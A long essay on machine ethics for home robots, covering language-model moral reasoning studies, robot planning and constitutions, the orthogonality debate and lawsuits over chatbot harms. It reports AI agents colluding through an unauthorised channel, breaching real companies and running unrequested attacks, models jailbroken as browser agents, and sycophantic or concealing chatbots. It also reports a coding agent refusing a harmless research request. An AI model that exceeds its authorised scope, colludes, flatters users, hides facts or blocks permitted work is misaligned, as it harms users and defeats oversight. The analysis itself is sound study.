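Claude's β for picking out what mattered was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second. By this formula, its chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53% to about 41%. The second result is a weakness, but it hardly shows that Claude can't recognize what matters morally. The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story but used each model's first attempt.

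The result matters for robots because a robot in a home has to work out for itself which facts are morally relevant. In the earlier example of the bereaved patient who refuses her tablet, the nurse needs skill to recognise Tuesday's funeral, rather than Tuesday's lunch, as the fact that matters. But none of the six models is current, and Lazar, who helped run these experiments, has since become more optimistic. He advises sceptics to put their own dilemmas to the best available model. That is a sensible way to correct an outdated impression, but it has the same weakness as Dillion's study, because a model that only imitated moral reasoning would also give a fluent answer.

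Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the "facsimile problem" and propose tests for it in a 2026 Nature article. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, told UAB Reporter (2026) that testers should write cases so unusual that no model can have read a discussion of them. One of the group's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should then change one detail at a time. Some changes should affect the model's answer, such as making a lie to a spouse part of a surprise party, while others should not, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday.

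A tester could change the story of the woman who wants a fourth glass of wine by adding sleeping pills, or a promise she made last month to stop at three. A model that reasons about her situation should then change its answer, or at least its reasons, but not if the tester only makes the glass green or relabels the options. A model that repeats standard advice about old people and alcohol might give the same warning with or without the pills.

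By this standard, the shifting verdicts that Cheung's and Oh's teams found count against the models they tested. People wouldn't get a perfect score either, since they also favour inaction for no good reason. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. Passing his tests would show that a model responds to the right considerations, but it wouldn't answer Véliz's objection, because a machine could respond to all of them without feeling anything.

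### From judgement to conduct

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, but their own survey shows that researchers have rarely tested the behaviour. Of 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025, 66 used fixed cases, which can show what a model says someone should do but not what the model would do with a task of its own. Only two let a model act in a situation that changed in response.

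A few studies test whether models' moral statements are consistent with each other. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes work by Nunes and colleagues (2024), who gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract values and then a set of concrete cases. The abstract answers accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' concrete answers, compared with 17% to 38% in people's. Nunes and colleagues called this moral hypocrisy, but that term usually means acting against one's stated values, and the study compared only statements.

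Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing conduct in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. They compared how models responded to harmful requests in a chat with what the same models did when controlling a web browser. Models that refused in the chat often went ahead in the browser. When people reworded the requests to get round the refusals, a GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and an o1-preview agent attempted 63.

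This is good evidence that what a chatbot says in conversation doesn't predict what it will do as an agent. It is less clear that the models acted against their own moral judgement. A refusal may be a habit learned in training for the chat format rather than a moral judgement, which would explain why the models stopped refusing when they used a browser. In a better experiment, researchers would ask the model whether the task was wrong, check that its answer stayed the same when they reworded the question, and then give it the task.

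Machines can also be more rigid than good judgement would allow. While preparing a study of what he calls "blind refusal", Lazar wanted to find people who had asked online how to get round unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's coding agent Codex refused to help. Anthropic's Claude was also reluctant, but it explained its concerns and agreed once he had answered them. Lazar takes this as a sign that Anthropic relies more on open-ended moral reasoning. This is one researcher's anecdote, but the same problem could arise in a care home, where a robot that treats every rule as binding would refuse to help a resident get round a silly rule about visiting hours.

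Engineers can narrow the gap between a model's moral judgements and its actions by connecting the two. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues built agents to play text-based adventure games, and used a language model's moral judgements to steer the agents' choices. MINT Lab reports that this cut immoral behaviour by 39% without making the agents worse at the games. A game is much simpler than a kitchen, but the result suggests that some of the gap comes from how the systems are built.

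### How a language model drives a robot

A language model only produces text, so a robot that uses one needs a way to turn text into movement. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential method developed at Google. The robot has a list of learned skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". When someone gives it an instruction, the language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second program estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the robot's current surroundings. The robot multiplies the two numbers, performs the skill with the highest result and repeats until the task is done.

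Suppose the woman asks such a robot for more wine. With invented numbers, "pick up the wine bottle" might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.5 for success, which multiply to 0.30. "Pick up the water jug" might score 0.2 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.18, so the robot picks up the wine. Neither score measures whether she should have it. Her sleeping pills can affect the choice only if the language model's input mentions them and the model therefore rates the wine as less useful.

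Some newer systems don't use a list of skills. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), for example, turns a camera image and an instruction directly into an arm movement. This makes a robot more flexible, but it removes the written plan, where a person or another program could most easily notice a problem.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2025) tested the planning stage in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They gave language models decisions that a robot among people might face, such as what expression to show someone or whom to trust. The models discriminated openly, for instance by labelling "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. Models also accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions given in ordinary language, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids.

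The models in these tests answered in text, so no robot took anyone's wheelchair, and a real robot might lack the skill to carry out what its model had accepted. The study first appeared in 2024, and its models, such as GPT-3.5, are well behind current ones. It still undermines the assumption that a model trained to be polite in conversation will be safe when it plans the actions of a robot with arms. A robot could take away someone's walking frame without using bad language or bumping into anyone.

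### Written rules for robots

If a robot gently sets a plastic bowl on a hob that is switched on, a collision sensor will miss the danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests for dangers like this. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, and built it partly from images of real places and partly from hospital reports of injuries.

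The same paper proposes that robots follow a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language. A program drafts rules from examples of undesirable situations, then amends those that are too crude. Before the robot acts, the language model compares the proposed action with the rules and can reject it. Scheutz and Malle's software also checked each action beforehand, but it looked for the action on a list, whereas the language model has to interpret a written rule.

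With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts matched human preferences 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules that people had written. The model and the people still disagreed on roughly one verdict in six. How much that matters depends on the cases, because being too cautious about a bowl is only a nuisance, while being too relaxed about a hob could start a fire. Like Delphi's accuracy, the figure measures agreement with people, who could be wrong or divided.

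Applying rules written in plain language still takes moral judgement. Lazar argues that any set of rules for an AI agent will be incomplete and ambiguous, so the agent has to interpret it. A rule such as "do not let a person come to harm" can't be applied to the wine until someone decides whether a hangover counts as harm, and whether overruling her would be a worse harm.

Whoever writes the rules also decides much of the ethics in advance. *Governing AI through character* examines the principles that Anthropic has published for Claude and finds that the company often introduces its own judgements early, through the principles, labels and thresholds it chooses. Terms such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case, and turning them into a portable list hides some of the disagreement. The same would be true of a robot's constitution, though the people living under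 it might be a single household, such as a widow living alone.

### Current systems on Moor's scale

*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites Moor's view that how much knowledge of ethics robots could acquire is an "open and empirical question". A good advice chatbot now looks like what Moor called an explicit ethical agent. It can name the woman's medicines, her safety and her right to decide, use them to argue for a recommendation, and do the same for a problem in another field. Formosa and Ryan expected this breadth only from general-purpose machines, which they thought were a long way off.

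The case against this classification is that an explicit agent must use ethical considerations to decide, and a model may only mention them. If changing a label reverses a model's verdict, the considerations in its answer can't have determined that verdict. Its explanations are also unreliable evidence of how it decided. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025), who tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterward.

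What kind of ethical agent a robot is depends on how its parts are connected. A speed limit on the arm makes a robot an implicit ethical agent, like Moor's cash machine, whatever its language model can discuss. If the model weighs the sleeping pills against the woman's wishes and its conclusion determines whether the arm reaches for the bottle, the robot is an explicit agent in that decision, though perhaps a poor one. If a separate controller carries out her order whatever the model concludes, the robot is still an implicit agent, even though it can talk about ethics. These experiments did not test for consciousness or free will, so they give no reason to call any current system a full ethical agent.

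## Whether ethical understanding comes with human-level intelligence

People disagree about whether robots will become safer as machines get more intelligent. If a machine as intelligent as a person would also come to understand ethics as people do, the danger from amoral machines will shrink on its own, and a family worried about its grandmother's robot can wait for a better one. If intelligence and ethical understanding are separate, each new model can be more capable without having any more concern for the people it might hurt.

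### The robot saint

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, rejected the writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which make a robot protect and obey people, as "laws for slaves". He wanted robots to behave like ethical people, and described what one would need in order to follow utilitarianism. It would have to describe its situation, list its possible actions, predict the result of each and evaluate those results. To evaluate a result, it would add up how well everyone fares:

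Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the happiness of person i, and wᵢ is how much that person counts. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

Hardly anyone could live by the utilitarian's weights. Before every restaurant meal, you would have to ask whether the money should feed starving children instead. Gips wrote that few people are moral saints but a robot could be one, and that a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands of them to help people. He wondered whether anyone would like the results, and suggested that such a robot might do best as an adviser.

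In his formula, the ethics comes from the weights given to each person's happiness. Suppose a companion robot could talk its owner into an expensive subscription that would lower her happiness by 8 units and raise that of the company's owner by 5. (These numbers are invented.) If both people have a weight of 1, the total is −3, so the robot doesn't mention the subscription. If engineers give the company's owner a weight of 1 and the robot's owner 0, the total is 5, and the robot makes the sale. A more intelligent robot would estimate the changes in happiness more accurately and think of better sales pitches, but it would have the same weights.

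The philosopher Eric Dietrich gives a reason to expect a machine to weigh others' interests better than a person does. *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011) argues that evolution limits how moral people can become, because it left them with strong preferences for their own kin and group. Dietrich claims, for example, that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse, and compares this with langur monkeys, whose new dominant males kill their predecessors' infants. To grow morally, a person has to make what he calls the Copernican turn, which means recognising that other people have hopes and pains like hers and concluding that they matter because she does. He argues that a machine without our evolutionary past could go further in this than we can. Dietrich thinks people should build such machines and then "usher in our own extinction", which he had already described in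 *After the Humans are Gone* as the best thing that could happen to humans.

J. Storrs Hall argues in his book *Beyond AI* that people became morally better because they became smarter. He expects AI to improve in the same way and become a wise friend to us.

Dietrich thinks the Copernican turn takes sympathy as well as intellect, and engineers would have to build the sympathy in. Evolution gave people both sympathy and cruelty, so a machine that didn't evolve starts with neither. Current language models are still partly shaped by evolution, because they learn from what people have written. This may be why the robot planners that Azeem's team tested labeled "mute" people untrustworthy. If Dietrich is right about what a morally superior machine would conclude, an old man might reasonably prefer a slightly less moral one.

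### Petersen's argument

Gips and Dietrich rely on engineers to supply the ethics. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from intelligence itself. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about superintelligent machines, which would far surpass people in almost every intellectual task. In Bostrom's best-known example, such a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

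Petersen first argues that this goal is hard to state precisely. It is unclear whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left. Programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. One objection is that this is impossible, because the machine would need a standard to learn that one version of the goal is better than another, and that standard would then have been its real goal all along. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence, which means fitting beliefs and goals together without treating any as fixed. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has improved his goals, even though he had no precise higher goal to check them against.

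Petersen then argues that coherence leads to concern for others. He borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she also has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent planner would avoid this by treating its future self as a partner.

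Software can copy and split itself, so a machine would not sharply distinguish its future self from another machine that continues its project. Petersen thinks it would not sharply distinguish itself from the designers who began the project either, so it would interpret "make paperclips" by asking why they wanted paperclips. Because the designers' goals are connected to other people's, the machine would eventually look for a coherent way to serve everyone's goals. Petersen finds it plausible that ethical reasoning is just this search.

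The first half of this argument applies well to a home robot. "Look after my mother" is at least as vague as "make paperclips", and a robot can't fill in the details without learning what she wants and what her son meant. The second half is much weaker. A robot could learn exactly what its designers wanted without adopting their goals, as a con man learns what his victim wants. Petersen says only that, for a machine, learning its designers' goals is highly relevant to learning its own, and "maybe the same thing". He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone could coherently want as much suffering as possible.

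Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely would all be true about 30% of the time, so a reader can find each step of his argument plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly. If a company trained its companion robot only to maximise minutes of conversation, the robot might have such a goal, and Petersen's argument would then give no reason to expect it to treat its owner ethically.

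### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, so an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

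Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any end, so a machine could become more intelligent without acquiring better goals. He thinks this seems strange because people tend to expect anything intelligent to have human-like motives. An alien from a social species might have some of these motives, such as resentment of freeloaders, because it would have evolved too. A machine need not have such motives, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

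He allows minor exceptions. For instance, a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motives, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. One objection is that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths, and that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved to act on it. The philosopher David Hume rejected the second claim because he thought beliefs cannot move anyone without a desire. Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might be moved by the belief that cruelty is wrong but have another desire strong enough to override it. It might also plan very well while lacking whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths, or be so alien that nothing in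 it works like a belief or a desire.

*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of the range of combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom describes. This objection seems right for machines that think much as people do, but it is weaker for a machine that lacks the moral faculty.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and he notes that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to install. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version, which holds that superintelligent agents with nearly any goal could exist, and that people able to build human-level AI could give a very wide range of goals to it and to any superintelligence they could build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by using the modest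 claim that amoral AI is possible to support a much stronger one.

Someone deciding whether to live with a robot needs to know how likely it is to be amoral, since people already share buildings with neighbours who could in principle be murderers. That likelihood depends on what companies train robots to do and how well the training works. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build. Chatbots that can discuss most everyday moral problems give Davis's position some support, at least when it comes to knowing what to say.

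### What counts as human-level

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Bostrom's warning relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". When people say a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine a general intelligence like ours, only greater. When they say it could have any goal, they imagine an instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal and never questions it.

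Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to follow orders, while the general has to notice when the problem has changed, and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, and they see no reason why such a machine couldn't question its own goals. They also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that realises it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first thought but not the second.

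This is a good objection to the view that the machine couldn't have the second thought, but the machine could have it and carry on as before. When people question a goal, they usually judge it by other things they care about, and a machine that cared only about Go would have nothing else to judge its goal by. Bostrom also expects most agents to protect their present goals, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people do sometimes revise their goals and act accordingly. A language model may be more like people than like AlphaGo here, because its training text is full of conflicting goals.

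The answer also depends on what forecasters count as human level. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with extra features designed by OpenAI, on a test that people can solve completely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's date for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation is 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

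A machine that met the institute's definition would have to outperform good judges, so in theory it would need excellent moral judgement. Formosa and Ryan similarly treat building moral machines as part of the problem of building general AI. The machine Clark describes would only have to be good at AI research, and it might achieve that without much ethical understanding.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

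Even a machine with a judge's understanding of ethics might not act on it. Bostrom accepted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. This is compatible with his orthogonality thesis, because a machine could work out what people ought to do and use the answer only to predict what they will do.

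Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but isn't moved to change them. Philosophers call a similar failure in people weakness of will. Müller and Cannon accept that such a machine might be possible, but say that anyone whose argument relies on it has to show that moral insight can exist without motivation. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and motivation. Research on psychopaths is some evidence against him, since psychopaths judge most cases much as other people do but seem to care less.

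Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the improved AlphaGo supposedly couldn't have, including that keeping a promise is better than breaking it and that stabbing someone hurts them. Any current chatbot can produce both sentences and explain them. When a system built on such a model does harm, it probably isn't because its training lacked the relevant moral ideas.

### Systems that exceeded their permission in 2026

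In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when many of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published a report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of those joined the attack. METR thought their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

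Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the company's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.

In simulated tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models sometimes exceeded their permissions. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the institute's test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

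This comparison is the most direct evidence here on whether more capable models keep better to what people have authorised. The more capable model did worse, completing attacks more than four times as often. But the figures exclude failed attempts, so Sol may have tried more often than 6.3% of the time. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, also did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests. The most capable models did not always score best on MoReBench's tests of moral reasoning either.

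A lack of ethics explains some of these cases better than others. Anthropic's models were being tested on hacking, and if they had good reason to think their targets were part of the exercise, the breaches are evidence of poor containment but reveal little about the models' values. A conscientious human tester given the wrong list of targets might have done the same damage, although she would probably have stopped once she noticed that a target was real.

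Training is a more likely explanation for what happened at Hugging Face. If developers reward agents for high scores, the agents may learn to focus on whatever produces the score. Petersen describes a simple version of this problem, in which a machine rewarded for camera images of paperclips learns to look at photographs of them. Containment also failed, since the agents could communicate and reach a real company. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, but that isn't evidence that they had scruples, because some may never have received the plan.

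The British result is harder to attribute to poor containment, because the attack stayed inside the simulation and nobody had asked for it. It suggests that the model's own restraint was weak once OpenAI's safeguards were off. Without knowing how the model would judge such an attack, nobody can tell whether it lacked moral understanding or had it and ignored it.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so they don't refute Petersen or prove the orthogonality thesis. They are closer to the danger Müller and Cannon accept, which is capable instrumental AI that people design or use badly. But they count against the hope that a family can just wait for a cleverer robot, because some of the most capable models of 2026 broke limits that a much simpler program could not have broken.

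### When the amoral machine is persuasive

An owner's main protection against a bad robot is that she can say no. This works well against a clumsy robot, whose sales pitch would probably put her on her guard, but less well against a persuasive one. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

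Persuasion also weakens consent as a safeguard. If the robot talked the woman who wants a fourth glass of wine into setting or dropping a three-glass limit, her agreement no longer shows what she wanted before the conversation. A rule that the robot may act only with its owner's permission would barely restrain it, because it could persuade the owner to give permission.

This is harder for other people to notice when they trust the robot. A son who lives abroad may rely on the robot's daily reports about his mother, which would also be reports on the robot's own conduct. If its maker had trained it to keep customers, it might learn not to mention that she cried or asked to send it back. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, point out that machine ethics usually assumes that artificial agents are less capable than people and that their designs improve gradually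 within a human society. Relatives and regulators can correct such a machine, but only if they know it has misbehaved.

The harm can also spread beyond the household when people can't tell machines from humans. An old man who gets a worried phone call from a neighbour normally takes the worry as a sign of goodwill, because few people can fake worry well for long. A machine could fake it indefinitely, with thousands of people at once. If he learns to distrust such calls, he will also be colder to a real neighbour who calls to check on him.

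## Harm to users of companion chatbots, toys and home robots

Many people who use companion chatbots become attached to them despite knowing they are talking to a program, so a machine can influence someone without passing for human. If one of these users comes to harm, the machine's lack of ethics is only one possible explanation. The product may have lacked a fixed safety rule that could have prevented the harm without any judgement by the machine. The harm might also follow from a commercial choice, such as letting children use the product, in which case the remedy lies with the company. Several of these explanations can be true of the same case.

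Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, in which each side presents its own version of events. In the rulings described here, no court decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. He had used the app since April 2023. Garcia alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a character in *Game of Thrones*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). She also alleged that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Duffy (2026) reports from court documents that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home"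 to it in the moments before his death (*Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but in 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. In January 2026 the defendants, who included Google and the app's two founders, settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases. They did not publish the terms, and no jury heard the evidence.

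A fixed rule could have dealt with part of what Garcia described. Whenever a user writes about killing himself, the program could drop the character and direct him to a crisis line. "Come home" is harder for a rule to catch, because the words are innocent when a mother texts them to a son who is late for dinner. They are alarming only in light of what this boy had written before, and connecting the two takes judgement.

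But the company let Setzer use the app at 14. According to the lawsuit, the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Its characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", which made them seem more human. In autumn 2025 the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Such an age limit, if properly enforced, would have kept Setzer away from the chatbot however badly it behaved.

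Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and operational troubles (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). It had roughly 12 million active users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company hoped to use bankruptcy to resolve every claim against it. These claims include Kentucky's allegation that its chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves and Pennsylvania's allegation that the chatbots posed as doctors.

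On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app with a bid worth over $32 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a judge still had to approve the sale. The buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18. State attorneys general had opposed the sale of user data, including children's chat records. A teenager who confides in a chatbot as a friend doesn't expect a bankruptcy court to decide who gets the conversation, and the court would have had that role even if the chatbot could reason about ethics.

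### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. In its response that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over nine months, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, the Russian technology site Ferra.ru reported in *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*. The company also pointed to his history of depression. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI had not properly answered the family's concerns.

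If OpenAI is right about the hundred referrals, a fixed rule worked as designed and Raine still died. A teacher who had given a pupil a helpline number three times, and then heard the same plan a fourth time, would ring his parents instead of repeating the number. She would be judging the whole history, which a rule that checks each message separately cannot do.

A stricter rule, such as one that locks the account or alerts a parent after the second warning, might have worked without any judgement. OpenAI has since added parental controls. But the stricter rule would also report a girl who is writing a short story about suicide, and it would alert the parents of a boy who is desperate because of them.

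In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined Raine's case with 11 others against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). He paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to the combined proceedings. Raine's father had opposed the move. The order concerns only how the courts will manage the cases.

### Delusions and flattery

One of those 12 cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate is suing in the state court, and Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy, that computer chips had been implanted in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the federal suit to continue alongside the state one,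 ruling only that the two were different enough for both to proceed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

A list of forbidden topics would not have helped much. Nobody would put "my mother is spying on me" on such a list, because some mothers do spy on their sons. A sensible listener would ask Soelberg why he thought so, decline to agree, and perhaps urge him to see a doctor. If the allegations are true, this is one of the stronger cases for giving chatbots better judgement, though it is less clear that the missing judgement was ethical. A program built with strict standards of evidence, but no concern for Soelberg's welfare, would also have refused to confirm that there were implanted chips.

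Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's design, alleging in a memorandum to the Superior Court of California that OpenAI built the product to foster dependency. They list its human-like mannerisms, constant availability, memory that stores intimate details, and heightened sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. OpenAI has admitted a problem with sycophancy in general, but not that it caused these injuries. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had withdrawn an update to the model after a few days because relying too much on short-term feedback from users had made the model's answers supportive but insincere.

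People tend to reward agreement, so a company that trains a model on their approval will tend to get one that flatters them. The flattery is a commercial choice in that the company decided what to reward, even if it wanted something better. A model trained this way may flatter its users however much it knows about ethics.

### Rules against judgement in two later suits

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 at 31, argue for fixed rules. They allege that ChatGPT designed a plan for her to come off her seizure medicine and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. The spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override,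 but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

A ban on all advice about prescriptions would be too broad. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and many of them probably have harmless questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food. The program could instead refuse to plan anyone's withdrawal from a prescribed medicine without a doctor, and never advise a patient to hide something from a doctor. This narrower rule would cover what the family alleges. EthEl, the Andersons' medication robot, contacted a doctor when a patient's refusal to take medicine became dangerous, but a general chatbot usually has no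 doctor to contact.

The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, would have been harder to prevent with a rule. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the account of his parents, who sued in October 2026. They say he began by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. They allege that over three months the conversation moved from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism, and that the chatbot reinforced troubling ideas about death even though it knew his age.

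No reasonable rule would stop a 15-year-old from discussing Nietzsche. A good philosophy teacher might notice over several weeks that the boy no longer treated the subject as philosophy, and she would respond to that change rather than to his latest question. But a fixed rule could have covered one night the family describes. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody.

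### The states' suits and the limits of court cases

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children and other vulnerable users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want the courts to order changes to the chatbot, impose penalties and make OpenAI hand over the profits it made from young users who were harmed. The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026).

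The eight states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints.

Even if every allegation were true, lawsuits could not show how often chatbots harm people, because families sue after a death and not after a conversation that went well. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or more than a million of around 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, and their last messages will look incriminating in court. Court records also leave out anyone who may be alive because of a conversation with the chatbot. Researchers have to compare users to learn whether chatbots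 make people better or worse off on average.

### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. Some participants typed, while others spoke to a chatbot with either a neutral or a more expressive voice. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything the participant liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, and the researchers measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

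The version of the chatbot that people received made little clear difference, but those who chose to spend more time with it ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less.

The trial can't show that long conversations with a chatbot make people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but the participants decided how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

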